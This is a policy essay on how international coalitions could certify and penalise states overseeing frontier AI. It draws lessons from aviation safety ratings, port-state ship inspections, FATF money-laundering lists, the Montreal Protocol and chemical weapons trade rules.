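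This affects what governments can reasonably punish. Suppose the home state's laboratory holds a certificate showing that evaluators attacked the final version of its model for six weeks and obtained useful help with a pathogen in 3 of 10,000 attempts. The home state may find this acceptable while the objecting state does not, and the certifier cannot settle that disagreement. But if the laboratory had skipped the test, altered the model afterwards or concealed an incident, the certifier could prove it, and a coalition or a single regulator could penalize that breach with much less risk of punishing a state over an honest disagreement.

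## What aviation and shipping show about combining common standards with national checks

Governments already penalise one another for supervising dangerous machines badly. In aviation, the United States and the European Union restrict airlines from countries whose regulators do not meet International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) standards. In shipping, inspectors board foreign vessels in port and detain those that break international rules. Trager and colleagues based their plan for certifying states partly on these two industries.

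### How an aviation standard takes effect

ICAO's 193 members elect a Council of 36 states every three years, and the Council adopts the organisation's standards. Under Article 90 of the 1944 Chicago Convention (text on PacLII, an online law library), adopting a standard takes two-thirds of the Council's votes, or 24 states. The standard takes effect within three months, or a longer period that the Council sets, unless a majority of all members, at least 97, register their disapproval. A member that doesn't respond therefore has the same effect on the outcome as one that approves.

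A government can still decline to follow a standard. Under Article 38, it must notify ICAO of the difference if it finds the standard impracticable or prefers a different rule, and ICAO informs every other member. Article 33 makes this less attractive, because other states need not recognise the government's certificates for aircraft or crew if the requirements behind them are less strict than ICAO's minimum. An aircraft that falls short of an airworthiness standard must have its failings listed on its certificate, and it can fly abroad only with the permission of the states it enters.

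A reluctant government therefore has less reason to fight over the text, because it can keep its own rule at home. The others can turn its aircraft away, so they do not need its consent. Under a similar treaty for frontier AI, the home state could announce that it would not apply the pathogen test, and the objecting state could refuse the laboratory's model without breaking any promise.

ICAO cannot ground an airline itself. Under the Convention, if an airline defies a final ruling in a dispute between states, every member must close its airspace to that airline, and a state in default loses its vote. But the Council did not decide a dispute on its merits until May 2025, when it found that Russia had breached the Convention in the 2014 shooting-down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. Governments that wanted quicker enforcement have had to act on their own.

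### ICAO's audits of states

ICAO audits its members by asking each country's aviation authority hundreds of standard questions about its laws, staff, licensing, inspections and handling of known problems. If the authority cannot produce enough evidence that it complies, the auditors mark the answer unsatisfactory. A country's score is essentially the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily.

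States scored an average of 68.67% in audits from 2022 to 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. Of the eight elements ICAO assesses, states scored lowest on resolving known safety problems (57%), followed by continuing surveillance and having qualified technical staff (both 63%). These weaknesses are harder to fix than a gap in the law. An auditor of AI regulators would probably find the same pattern, and would learn little from reading a country's AI statute.

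A score can also go badly out of date. La Nación's *Costa Rica cae en nota de seguridad aérea de OACI* reports that Costa Rica scored 89.7% in 2017 and 61.9% when ICAO's auditors returned in late 2025. Its score for personnel licensing fell from 91.3% to 39.2%. For eight years, anyone who looked up the country's rating saw the old figure. An AI regulator that depended on a few testers could decline much faster, since a laboratory could hire them all in a month.

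### Mexico's downgrade

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, began assessing its foreign counterparts after a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990, according to an FAA order. It assesses the regulators of countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to, or sell seats through American partners. A country gets Category 1 if its regulator meets ICAO's standards and Category 2 if it does not. Because the FAA applies ICAO's standards rather than its own, more detailed rules, each country it assesses has already had a chance to object to the standard or notify ICAO that its own rules differ.

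Mexico lost its Category 1 rating on 25 May 2021, after a reassessment from October 2020 to February 2021. The FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021) sets out the consequences. Mexican airlines could keep existing flights to the United States but could not add services or routes. American airlines had to stop selling seats on Mexican flights under their own flight numbers, and the FAA inspected Mexican aircraft more closely.

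American airlines could still add flights to Mexico, so they gained business from the downgrade that Mexican competitors might have won. That makes it harder for an enforcer to look impartial. But the downgrade also hurt Delta, which owned part of Aeroméxico and had been selling seats on its flights.

To regain Category 1, Mexico had to correct the failings and pass another review. The FAA sent experts several times under technical assistance agreements and restored the rating on 14 September 2023, almost 28 months after the downgrade (FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023)). The FAA audited Mexico again this year, raising 21 findings on 339 items, and will announce the result in February 2027, according to La Razón's *Auditoría de FAA arroja 21 observaciones de seguridad* (2026).

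This is close to what Chayes and Chayes recommended, with experts helping a government that lacked capacity, except that a penalty applied throughout. The help probably worked better because Mexican airlines lost money every month their government delayed.

India's case shows that two auditors can apply the same standard and disagree. ICAO raised two serious concerns in December 2012 and accepted India's corrections in August 2013. The FAA sent its own team the next month and downgraded India in January 2014, according to ETV Bharat's *FAA Completes Audit Of India's Aviation Safety Oversight Standards* (2026). Hindustan Times' *US FAA to assess India's aviation safety oversight* gives a shortage of flight operations inspectors as the main reason. India regained its rating in April 2015. The separate American check gave India a second reason to hire inspectors, but it also meant that India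 had to satisfy the FAA as well as ICAO.

### The EU's air safety list

The European Union goes further than freezing routes. Since 2006, the European Commission has published a list of airlines that cannot fly to, from or over EU territory. The list can include airlines that do not serve Europe, as a warning to travellers (Delpero, *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why?*, 2026). It now has 154 airlines, including 126 that are listed because the Commission does not trust the authorities that certify them in 16 countries (KT Press, *All Tanzanian, Congolese Airlines Banned From EU Skies*, 2026). Another 22 are Russian, and the Commission judged the remaining six individually.

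A ban on a whole country punishes careful airlines along with reckless ones. Certifying states in AI has the same weakness. The EU partly avoids this problem in Angola's case by exempting TAAG Angola Airlines and Heli Malongo from its ban on airlines certified there. An AI coalition could do the same for a well-run laboratory in a badly regulated country, provided that outsiders could inspect the laboratory directly. However, the exemption would reduce the pressure on the government to improve, because its most influential company would no longer suffer.

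In June 2026 the European Commission removed all of Kyrgyzstan's airlines from the EU's list of banned carriers after 20 years. ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026) reports that the country's regulator had suspended the certificates of five airlines, leaving only seven, to get the ban lifted. TanzaniaInvest's *EU Ban on 34 Tanzania Airlines Remains in Place* (2026) reports that Tanzania, which joined the list in 2025, has received a visit from European experts and a promise of €2 million in assistance, but its airlines are still banned. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone were on the first list in 2006 and are on it today. A ban puts little pressure on a government whose airlines already had few prospects in Europe, and it does not supply the trained inspectors that a poor country lacks.

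The Commission has also had to defend the list against suspicions that it is political. It added 21 Russian airlines in April 2022, weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, because Russia had let them fly foreign-owned aircraft without valid airworthiness certificates. Adina Vălean, the transport commissioner, said this was a safety decision and "not another sanction", according to GTP Headlines (2022). The EU had already closed its airspace to Russian airlines as a sanction, so the listing changed little in practice. The European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) reports a survey in which 75% of Europeans trusted the Commission to update the list without political or economic influence. An AI regulator that used the same powers for both safety and sanctions would find it harder to keep the two separate.

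### Whether the checks made flying safer

Countries that follow ICAO's standards more closely have safer airlines. *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation* (Spence, 2013) compared states' compliance with their fatality rates and found that the rates fell as compliance rose, regardless of a state's wealth or the size of its airline industry. This makes wealth a less likely explanation for the link, but a competent government might still produce both good audit results and safe airlines. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of an audit, an American downgrade or a European ban.

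The figures for the industry body IATA's audits of individual airlines have a similar problem. Since 2005, airlines on its register have had 1.40 accidents per million flights, 60% lower than the 3.49 for other airlines. In *Which airlines have the lowest accident rates?*, Petersen (2023) credits the audit with lowering the rate "dramatically". But the airlines that seek the audit are probably better run, and many fly from better-equipped airports, so some of the difference would exist without the audit.

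Accidents are also too rare to show whether a downgrade made one country's airlines safer. Suppose its airlines make 50,000 flights a year and have two accidents per million flights. They would average one accident every ten years. If a downgrade led to reforms that halved the risk, the chance of a decade without an accident would rise from about 37% to 61%. A researcher who saw no accidents in ten years could not tell whether the reforms had worked. The *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index* reports that researchers broadly agree that accident statistics reveal little about differences between individual airlines, for much the same reason.

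There is fairly good evidence that outside ratings can make governments supervise better. Besides the cases of Mexico and Kyrgyzstan, India's regulator conducted two rounds of airline inspections before the FAA's visit in November 2026 and planned a third. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* quotes someone involved in the American programme who credits it with raising standards in more than 100 countries, though that is a supporter's estimate. The ratings probably also reduced deaths, but that is much harder to prove.

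### Europe's charge on airline emissions

The FAA's ratings and the EU's list enforce standards that governments had already agreed. With greenhouse gases from aviation, the EU acted without an agreed standard. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to work through ICAO to limit emissions from international aviation, but more than a decade later ICAO had set no binding limit. The EU therefore brought airlines into its own emissions trading system from 1 January 2012.

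Airlines had to surrender one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted on any flight to or from an EU airport, though they would receive most of the allowances free. The duty was contentious because it covered the whole flight. For example, an American airline flying from San Francisco to London would have to account to a European government for fuel it burned over Nevada.

American airlines sued, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled against them in December 2011. China forbade its airlines to take part. In February 2012 more than 20 governments, including the United States, China, India and Russia, met in Moscow and drew up possible countermeasures, and Airbus complained that China was holding back aircraft orders. The US Congress passed a law allowing the transport secretary to bar American airlines from complying. In November 2012 the Commission proposed suspending the charge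 for intercontinental flights to give ICAO time to negotiate, while keeping it for flights within Europe.

ICAO's Assembly agreed in October 2013 to develop a global scheme and adopted one, CORSIA, in October 2016. Airlines buy credits from projects that reduce emissions elsewhere, but only for emissions above a baseline, now 85% of the 2019 level. If the covered flights emitted 100 million tonnes in 2019 and 95 million in a later year, airlines would have to offset the 10 million tonnes above the 85 million baseline. Participation has been voluntary since 2021 and becomes compulsory in 2027 for most states with large airline industries.

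The timing suggests that the European charge helped produce the agreement. ICAO had gone fifteen years without a scheme, then adopted one within five years of the charge. The EU had also made its suspension temporary, so the full charge would return if the talks failed. The Paris climate agreement of December 2015 also contributed, by making inaction by airlines look worse. Airlines also wanted one global scheme instead of many national ones, though they had less reason to fear national schemes before Europe started one.

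The charge probably brought the agreement forward by some years but did little to make it strict. By 2016 everyone knew that the EU had backed down once under threats of retaliation. In the earlier bargaining example, a threat makes a reluctant state accept a stricter standard only to the extent that the state believes the threat, and here reluctant states only weakly believed the EU's.

### Port inspections

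A shipowner can choose which country regulates the ship, which creates a problem that aviation mostly avoids. The country of registration, or flag state, certifies the vessel and often delegates the surveys to private classification societies. Some flag states earn fees by registering foreign-owned ships, so they have a reason to be lenient.

Port states provide the second check. In 1982, fourteen European countries agreed to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding. The agreement is voluntary and now has 27 active members, including Canada. Their officers check ships against international rules on safety, pollution and working conditions, record the results in a shared database, and detain a ship until its owner fixes serious faults. They apply the rules even to ships from states that have not ratified them, so a flag state gains nothing by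 staying out of a convention.

In 2025 officers carried out 16,474 inspections and found deficiencies in 9,879 of them, about 60%, according to the Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026). They detained ships in 688 inspections (4.18%), up from about 3% in 2019, and the number of ships refused access to ports rose to 19. The Paris MoU could not trace the increase to any particular kind of fault. Inspectors pick ships partly by risk, so the rate does not describe shipping as a whole.

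The members publish a white, grey and black list of flag states, based on three years of results for every flag with at least 30 inspections. They compare each flag's detention rate with a 7% benchmark and allow a margin for chance, which is wider for small fleets.

| Flag, 2023–2025 | Inspections | Detentions | Rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
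| Sierra Leone | 172 | 10 | 5.8% | Grey |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |

Panama and Sierra Leone have almost the same detention rate, but Panama has enough inspections to show that its true rate is very probably below 7%. Tanzania had 205 inspections and would have stayed off the black list with 21 or fewer detentions.

A flag's colour affects how often officers board its ships. A ship can qualify as low-risk only if its flag is white-listed and has been audited by the International Maritime Organization (IMO). Low-risk ships are due for a routine inspection only every two or three years, standard-risk ships every 10 to 12 months and high-risk ships every five or six months. Owners value less frequent inspections because an idle ship is expensive. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which have the largest registers of foreign-owned ships, are all on the white list, and a likely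 reason is that owners would leave a flag that caused their ships to be inspected more often.

The evidence that inspections prevent accidents is no stronger in shipping than in aviation. The Paris agreement's counterpart in Asia and the Pacific cites a falling casualty rate that correlates strongly with its detention rate, according to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. But both rates could also have fallen because owners replaced old ships.

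Eight other regional agreements and the US Coast Guard do similar work, which makes it harder for ships to avoid inspection by choosing another port. But some substandard ships now sail through members' coastal waters without calling at a port, so port officers never see them, and others use false flags or forged certificates.

### Double hulls

A country can also spread a new standard by controlling access to its ports. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of August 1990, which required new tankers trading in American waters to have a double hull, meaning two layers of steel with a gap between them, so that a hole in the outer layer need not release the cargo. The act also phased out most single-hulled tankers between 1995 and 2010.

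The IMO followed 19 months later, in March 1992, by requiring tankers ordered from July 1993 to have double hulls or an equivalent design. The United States did not accept this rule because it did not want the alternative design in its ports. The EU used the same method after the tanker Prestige sank off Spain in 2002. It banned single-hulled tankers carrying heavy oil from its ports in October 2003, and two months later the IMO brought forward its own deadlines.

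The spills had also created demand for stricter rules, so the American law was only part of the cause. But the law meant that any owner who might want American business had to order double hulls, because a tanker lasts for decades and its owner cannot know which ports it will visit. Other governments could then expect old single-hulled ships to move to countries that still admitted them, which gave those countries a reason to adopt the rule too.

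None of this applied to the emissions charge. An airline could pay it on flights to Paris and ignore it on flights to Tokyo, so compliance on one route did not spread to others. The double-hull law also made no claim on what a ship did outside American waters, and it mainly burdened shipowners, who had less political weight than the Chinese and American governments. (The United States was on the other side when it helped to stall the IMO's charge on ship emissions in 2025.)

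An AI requirement that changes how a developer trains a model would spread more like a double hull. If the objecting state requires the developer to remove dangerous virology from the training data, the developer may well sell the resulting model everywhere, because a second training run is expensive. If the state only requires a filter on answers, the developer can turn it on just for users in that country.

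### Models that never reach a port

A government can hold a foreign aircraft when it lands or a ship when it docks, but it has no such chance with a model that stays on a foreign company's servers. It can still make the company block local users, or fine its subsidiary. A milder penalty, modelled on the American practice of freezing new routes, would let the laboratory keep selling its existing models but not introduce new ones until its regulator passed a review. This suits frontier AI rather well, because the next model is usually the greater worry and existing customers would not suddenly lose a service.

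The freeze would not affect a model that people have already downloaded. Such models resemble ships that pass along the coast without entering port, except that anyone can copy a model. A government could inspect the data centres where companies run large models, because these are physical and fairly few, but one person can run a smaller model at home.

Aviation regulators also learn from crashes. Investigators recover flight recorders, identify the faulty part and warn every operator of the same aircraft. Other countries grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before investigators had read the recorders from its second crash, because they already knew that two of the aircraft had crashed within five months. Even so, accident investigation was the area where states scored worst in ICAO's audits, at 56%. If a criminal makes a pathogen with an AI model's help, investigators may find the laboratory equipment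 but never learn which model was used. An AI regulator would need incident reports from developers and records of use to replace the physical evidence that a crash leaves.

Any maritime authority can train someone to check fire doors, which are the most common single fault that Paris officers find, but few governments can test whether a frontier model would help someone with pathogens. Governments could borrow from the Paris agreement, which began as a voluntary arrangement among fourteen countries to share inspections under rules that others had written. Government AI safety institutes could divide the tests between them and keep a common database, so that a small country could act on results from a partner it trusts. A statistical list of good and bad states would not work, because the Paris members need 30 inspections to rate a flag and most countries with frontier laboratories have only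 one or two of them.

The biggest difference between aviation and AI is probably political. The countries under an EU-wide ban are mostly poor, and none builds large airliners. Mexico could not sensibly threaten economic retaliation against the United States over its safety rating. When Europe tried to charge American and Chinese airlines for emissions, it retreated within a year. The United States and China also have most of the leading AI laboratories. A system like aviation's might therefore improve oversight in Brazil or the United Arab Emirates long before it changed anything at laboratories in California or Hangzhou.

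The agreed standard would help somewhat even there. The FAA can tell Mexico that it is applying ICAO's rules, so Mexico can dispute the finding but can't easily dispute the test itself. No government can yet say that its pathogen test for AI applies internationally agreed rules. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of studies on international institutions, points out that formal treaties were easier to obtain when governments founded ICAO at the end of the Second World War than they are now. Governments could start with something narrower than the Chicago Convention, such as a shared rule on reporting serious incidents, adopted by a two-thirds vote, with a right to file differences. A state that filed a difference would stay in the system, and other states would know which of its assurances they could not rely on.

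## What finance, ozone and chemical weapons show about penalising outsiders

The countries that lose flights under American and European safety ratings already belong to ICAO and have formally accepted its standards. A coalition on frontier AI would also have to put pressure on states that never joined. Governments have tried this with money laundering, ozone-depleting chemicals and chemical weapons, and nearly every state eventually accepted the rules. Penalties were only part of the reason, and their effect depended on how much of the market the members controlled when the penalties began.

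### A joining example

Suppose five states, each with foreign trade worth 10, are outside a coalition. Complying with the coalition's rules would cost them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9. Members refuse to trade with outsiders, so an outsider loses a share of its trade equal to the coalition's share of the world market. An outsider joins if staying out would cost it more than complying, and each new member adds 10 percentage points to the coalition's share.

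The coalition starts with 15% of the market:

| Cost of complying | Coalition's share when the state decides | Trade lost by staying out | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 1.5 | Joins |
| 2 | 25% | 2.5 | Joins |
| 3 | 35% | 3.5 | Joins |
| 4 | 45% | 4.5 | Joins |
| 9 | 55% | 5.5 | Stays out |

If the coalition started with 5%, nobody would join. Even the state with a compliance cost of 1 would lose only 0.5 by staying out, and without that state the coalition would never grow enough for the others to join. The tipping point is 10%, and a coalition that starts slightly above it eventually gains four members.

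The founders can also change the costs. Giving each of the first four states aid worth slightly more than 0.5, a little over 2 in total, would make up for starting with only 5%. If a cheaper way to comply cut the last state's cost from 9 to 5, that state would join the larger coalition. But if outsiders could replace half of their lost trade by smuggling or by dealing with one another, even the coalition that started with 15% would attract nobody, because the first state would lose only 0.75 by staying out.

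### Barrett and Nordhaus

This example covers only trade. When a danger crosses borders, an outsider also benefits from the members' restraint without restraining itself. The economist Scott Barrett analysed this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). He called an agreement self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. He found that such agreements attract many states only when they achieve little more than the states would have achieved on their own.

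A simple version of his reasoning has ten states. Each state that adopts strict controls on AI loses 5.5 but makes all ten states, including itself, safer by an amount worth 1. If six states adopt them, each gets 6 in safety and is 0.5 better off. If one of the six left, the other five would each get only 5, so they would drop their controls and the state that left would lose its 0.5 gain too. A seventh state would get 7 − 5.5 = 1.5 by joining but 6 by staying out, so the group stops at six.

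If each state's controls were worth 3 instead of 1 to every state, cooperation would be far more valuable, yet only two of the ten states would cooperate. Two would be enough to make the effort worthwhile, so the other eight would benefit without adopting controls themselves.

A penalty can solve this. When controls are worth 1, any penalty above 4.5 makes each remaining outsider better off joining. Barrett showed in 1997 that a threat to ban trade with outsiders could sustain full participation if outsiders believed it. For the threat to be credible, members must prefer enforcing the ban to continuing to trade, which is more likely once many states have joined and few customers remain outside.

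William Nordhaus, another economist, tested a milder penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). In his simulations, 15 regions of the world decided whether to join a club whose members set a minimum price on carbon emissions and charged the same tariff on all imports from outsiders. No club survived without the tariff. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region, but at $100 even a 10% tariff, the highest he tried, left some regions outside. Downs and his colleagues found a similar pattern in tariff agreements, where deeper commitments needed heavier punishment.

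Nordhaus chose a flat tariff so that customs officers would not have to work out how much carbon went into each product. An AI coalition could likewise put a flat tariff on goods from uncertified states, so it would not have to find out whether a carmaker's engineers had used a particular model. But the tariff would also hit shoemakers who had nothing to do with AI, which would make it harder to defend under trade law. Nordhaus wanted governments to change trade law so that outsiders could not retaliate, but a real coalition could not count on that change.

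### How the Financial Action Task Force lists countries

The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to combat money laundering, and the FATF took on terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It has 40 members and decides by consensus. Around 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, most through regional bodies. The members write the rules, judge how well everyone follows them and publish lists of countries that fall short, most of which are not members.

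Experts from other governments and international organisations grade each country's laws from compliant to non-compliant and separately rate how well its system works in practice. A country with enough failing grades becomes eligible for listing and gets some time to improve. If it does not make enough progress, the members agree an action plan with its government and put the country on the "grey list", which they update three times a year. To get off the list, the country has to complete the plan, and inspectors then visit to confirm the changes.

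Most countries eventually get off the FATF's list. According to Morse's appendix to a 2019 article, the FATF listed 57 countries between February 2010 and June 2016 and had removed 46 of them by the end of that period. On 30 October 2026 its members removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, which had spent between two and four years on the list, according to the dates in Vesti.ru's *FATF*. In June they had added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq (FATF, 2026).

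The FATF also keeps a blacklist, separate from its grey list, which contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. It asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only to apply stricter checks to business with Myanmar, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). Grey-listing a country does not oblige banks to apply stricter checks to every customer connected with it.

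Banks often react to a listing anyway. Julia Morse, a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, explains that regulators in the main financial centres fine banks that fail to screen risky customers. Standard Chartered paid $1.1 billion for breaches of money-laundering rules and sanctions. The FATF's list gives banks a simple way to judge a country's risk. Customers in a listed country then face delays and higher fees, and some foreign banks stop dealing with the country. Local banks respond by pressing their own government to reform. Morse calls this process "unofficial market enforcement".

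This spares governments from agreeing on sanctions and paying for them. Trager and colleagues feared that members of an AI coalition would leave that burden to one another. Governments might copy the approach by fining cloud companies that rent out large amounts of computing power without checking who is using it and for what. If an international body then published a list of states with weak AI oversight, the cloud companies would have a reason to consult it. The fines would have to come first, because a list that companies could ignore without risk would be little more than a reprimand.

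### What listing costs a country

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) gives one of the highest estimates of the damage from gray-listing. It compares quarterly capital flows in 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, and flows also depend on conditions elsewhere, such as American interest rates. To account for this, Kida and Paetzold used lasso, a statistical technique that selects the most useful control variables from many candidates.

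They estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. They used quarterly GDP, so a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, would lose about $1.9 billion in a quarter. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans all fell by similar amounts. A simpler comparison of the quarters before and after listing showed that inflows dropped sharply and then recovered. Some money probably moved into informal channels, but not enough to explain the fall.

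Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, found a smaller fall of 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325–650 million for the same country. Banks often start to withdraw after a bad assessment, months before the FATF lists the country, and they tried to isolate the additional effect of formal listing. They also looked for a sudden change at the date of publication and found a drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points.

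After a country left the FATF's list, only 40–70% of the lost inflows came back. Lagarda and Verastegui think this is because banks find it expensive to rebuild relationships they have ended. A government has less reason to reform if it expects to recover only part of what it lost, and FATF members cannot order banks to return. Governments take longer to agree on official trade restrictions, but they can lift them on a fixed date.

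Other researchers have found little or no effect. Kida and Paetzold review a study of 38 tax havens that found no systematic change in bank flows. Morse's own estimate that listing cut international bank lending by around 15% relied on ten listed countries, and the effect disappears in a much larger sample. The average effect of listing is therefore uncertain. Its size may matter less than it seems, because a government that fears being listed may change its laws even if its fear is exaggerated.

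### Changing the law and changing conduct

The evidence that countries changed their laws is much stronger. In 2001 fewer than ten countries had made it a crime to finance terrorism. By 2009 about 20 had strong laws against it, and by 2015 more than 100 did. Morse attributes much of this to the current listing process, which began in February 2010.

*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) uses survival analysis to estimate how likely a country without a strong law is to adopt one in the next period. The main models cover up to 132 countries and 72 new laws, and account for differences such as FATF membership, alliance with the United States and earlier legislation. In most versions, listed countries adopted strong laws at roughly six to ten times the rate of unlisted ones. Morse estimates that after five years, almost all listed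 countries would have such a law, compared with about 25% of the others. The effect was larger in countries that depended more on international banking, which supports her explanation.

The comparison is imperfect because the FATF picked countries with poor laws, told them which laws to pass and kept them on the list until they had done so. Germany and Brazil moved more slowly, but nobody had given them a deadline. The results are good evidence that a penalty combined with a specific demand changes laws, but weaker evidence of what a general warning would achieve.

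Laws are also much easier to change than behaviour. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi, 2024) reports that 96% of states are compliant or largely compliant with the FATF's requirement to make money laundering a crime. Yet leaked documents showed that Swiss bankers at HSBC had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities. In experiments, banks often failed to screen customers as the law required, and banks in wealthy countries were among the worst. Assessors rated effectiveness as low on 84% of the outcomes they examined in the world's least developed countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

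The effect on crime is less clear. Morse finds fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks in countries that adopted comprehensive laws, but she warns that these governments may have been fighting terrorism harder in other ways. Nobody has good figures for how much money criminals launder. The FATF has responded by giving more weight to results in its new round of assessments, which started with Belgium and Malaysia (FATF 2025).

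An AI coalition could easily repeat this history. If the home state needed a certificate to keep buying chips, it could copy another country's AI law in a few months and appoint a regulator that never refused a release. The auditors would have to test the regulator's work, for instance by repeating one of its evaluations and comparing the results. They could do this only if the home state let them use the model.

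The penalties have also hurt people who had nothing to do with the offence. Morse describes how Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks were left with one each, and Vanuatu and Nauru lost foreign banking altogether for a time. Other regulations contributed to the banks' withdrawal, but companies that enforce a rule to avoid fines have little reason to distinguish carefully between a dangerous customer and an unprofitable one. A cloud company might similarly find it cheaper to drop every university in a listed country than to check what their researchers were doing.

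### The failure to list Russia

The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine and Western governments then tried several times to have Russia blacklisted. Kyiv Independent's *Anti-money laundering watchdog refuses to blacklist Russia* explains that this requires the agreement of all members. In October 2024 China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa were among the countries opposed, according to a Ukrainian presidential adviser quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Politico* (2024). At the end of October 2026 Russia was still suspended and on neither the blacklist nor the grey list.

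Some of the arguments for listing Russia were not about financial crime. Ukraine's Ministry of Finance cited Russia's arms trade with North Korea and its banking links with Iran, which are relevant to the FATF's work. But it also cited the destruction of the Nova Kakhovka dam and the stationing of nuclear weapons in Belarus. If the members had listed Russia for those last two reasons, they would have found it harder to persuade other governments that the lists depend on technical assessments.

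The European Union had previously followed the FATF's lists, but in December 2025 it acted alone. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/46* (2025) created a new category for countries that the FATF has suspended but not listed, and put Russia in it. The European Commission based the decision on technical weaknesses it found in the independence of Russia's financial intelligence unit, in information about who really owns companies and in the rules for crypto-assets.

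European banks must now examine transactions involving Russian companies and citizens more closely, including those that pass through third countries. The Warsaw think tank OSW expected banks in China, India and the United Arab Emirates to reduce their Russian business to protect their relations with European banks. But Russia's share of the EU's external trade had already fallen to around 1%, so the EU had little of its own trade left to use as pressure (OSW's *Russia added to the EU's 'blacklist' of money-laundering jurisdictions* (2025)).

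Consensus works reasonably well for the FATF when a listed country has no close ally among the members, but it protects countries that do. This is a problem for a coalition that wants to grow, because each new member makes exclusion more damaging to outsiders but may also veto a penalty against an ally. An AI coalition could borrow the WTO's reversed consensus rule, so that a failed audit triggered the penalty automatically unless all members agreed to stop it.

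### The Montreal Protocol

About two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosol cans, foams and solvents. The treaty could take effect only when at least 11 states with two-thirds of the world's consumption of these chemicals had ratified it. In terms of the joining example, the founders used this rule to ensure that the coalition would start well above its tipping point.

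Members of the Montreal Protocol banned imports of CFCs from non-members from 1990. In 1993 they also stopped exporting CFCs to non-members and importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A state outside the treaty would therefore have trouble buying the chemicals or selling goods made with them. A non-member could be exempted if members found that it obeyed the treaty's limits and had supplied the data to prove it, so a state could avoid the penalty without joining.

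The members also considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 they concluded that this was not feasible. A finished circuit board carries no trace of the solvent, just as a finished car carries no trace of an AI model that helped write its software. The treaty succeeded without this ban, so an AI coalition might also manage without tracing AI through supply chains, as long as it could restrict something easier to identify.

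Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years to meet the limits. In 1990 the members also agreed to create a Multilateral Fund, with contributions from industrialised countries, to pay the additional costs of switching to other chemicals. They set its first three-year budget at $160 million and promised to raise it to $240 million if China and India joined.

Substitutes kept these costs manageable. The United States had banned CFCs in most aerosol cans in 1978, and companies had found other propellants. In 1988 DuPont, the largest producer, announced it would phase out CFCs. Chemical companies expected to earn more from patented replacements than from an old product that anyone could make, and a ban on CFCs would help them sell the replacements.

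By September 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol, a first for any treaty. It is hard to tell how much the trade ban contributed, because the members introduced the ban, the money and the extra time within a few years of one another. The order in which countries joined gives some clues. China and India knew about the ban and the ten-year delay from 1987 but joined only in 1991 and 1992, after the industrialised countries had agreed to pay. South Korea, which exported refrigerators, air conditioners and cars, had much more to lose from the ban, and trade was probably an important reason it joined in 1992. Many small countries used few CFCs and produced none, so they gave up little by joining and gained access to the fund.

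The trade ban therefore seems to have mattered most for exporters, and the money seems to have mattered most for large developing countries, while the substitutes made both easier. Barrett considered the threat of trade restrictions essential because it stopped factories from moving to countries outside the treaty. He may well be right, but members hardly ever had to carry out the threat against a large country, so nobody knows what they would have done if one had refused to join.

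### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997. It bans the weapons, requires members to destroy their stocks and sends inspectors to chemical plants. Its trade rules vary with how dangerous a chemical is and how widely companies use it:

| Chemicals | Example | Trade with non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and their closest precursors, with few peaceful uses | Sarin | Banned since 1997 |
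| Precursors with limited commercial uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Banned since April 2000 |
| Chemicals that industry uses in large quantities | Phosgene, used in plastics | Exports allowed if the buyer's government certifies a peaceful use |

The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade rules gave companies a reason to support it. Before the US Senate voted in April 1997, the American chemical industry warned that it could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty days before it took effect. Senators also had security reasons for their votes, but the industry's support made it harder for opponents to argue that inspections would be too great a burden on business.

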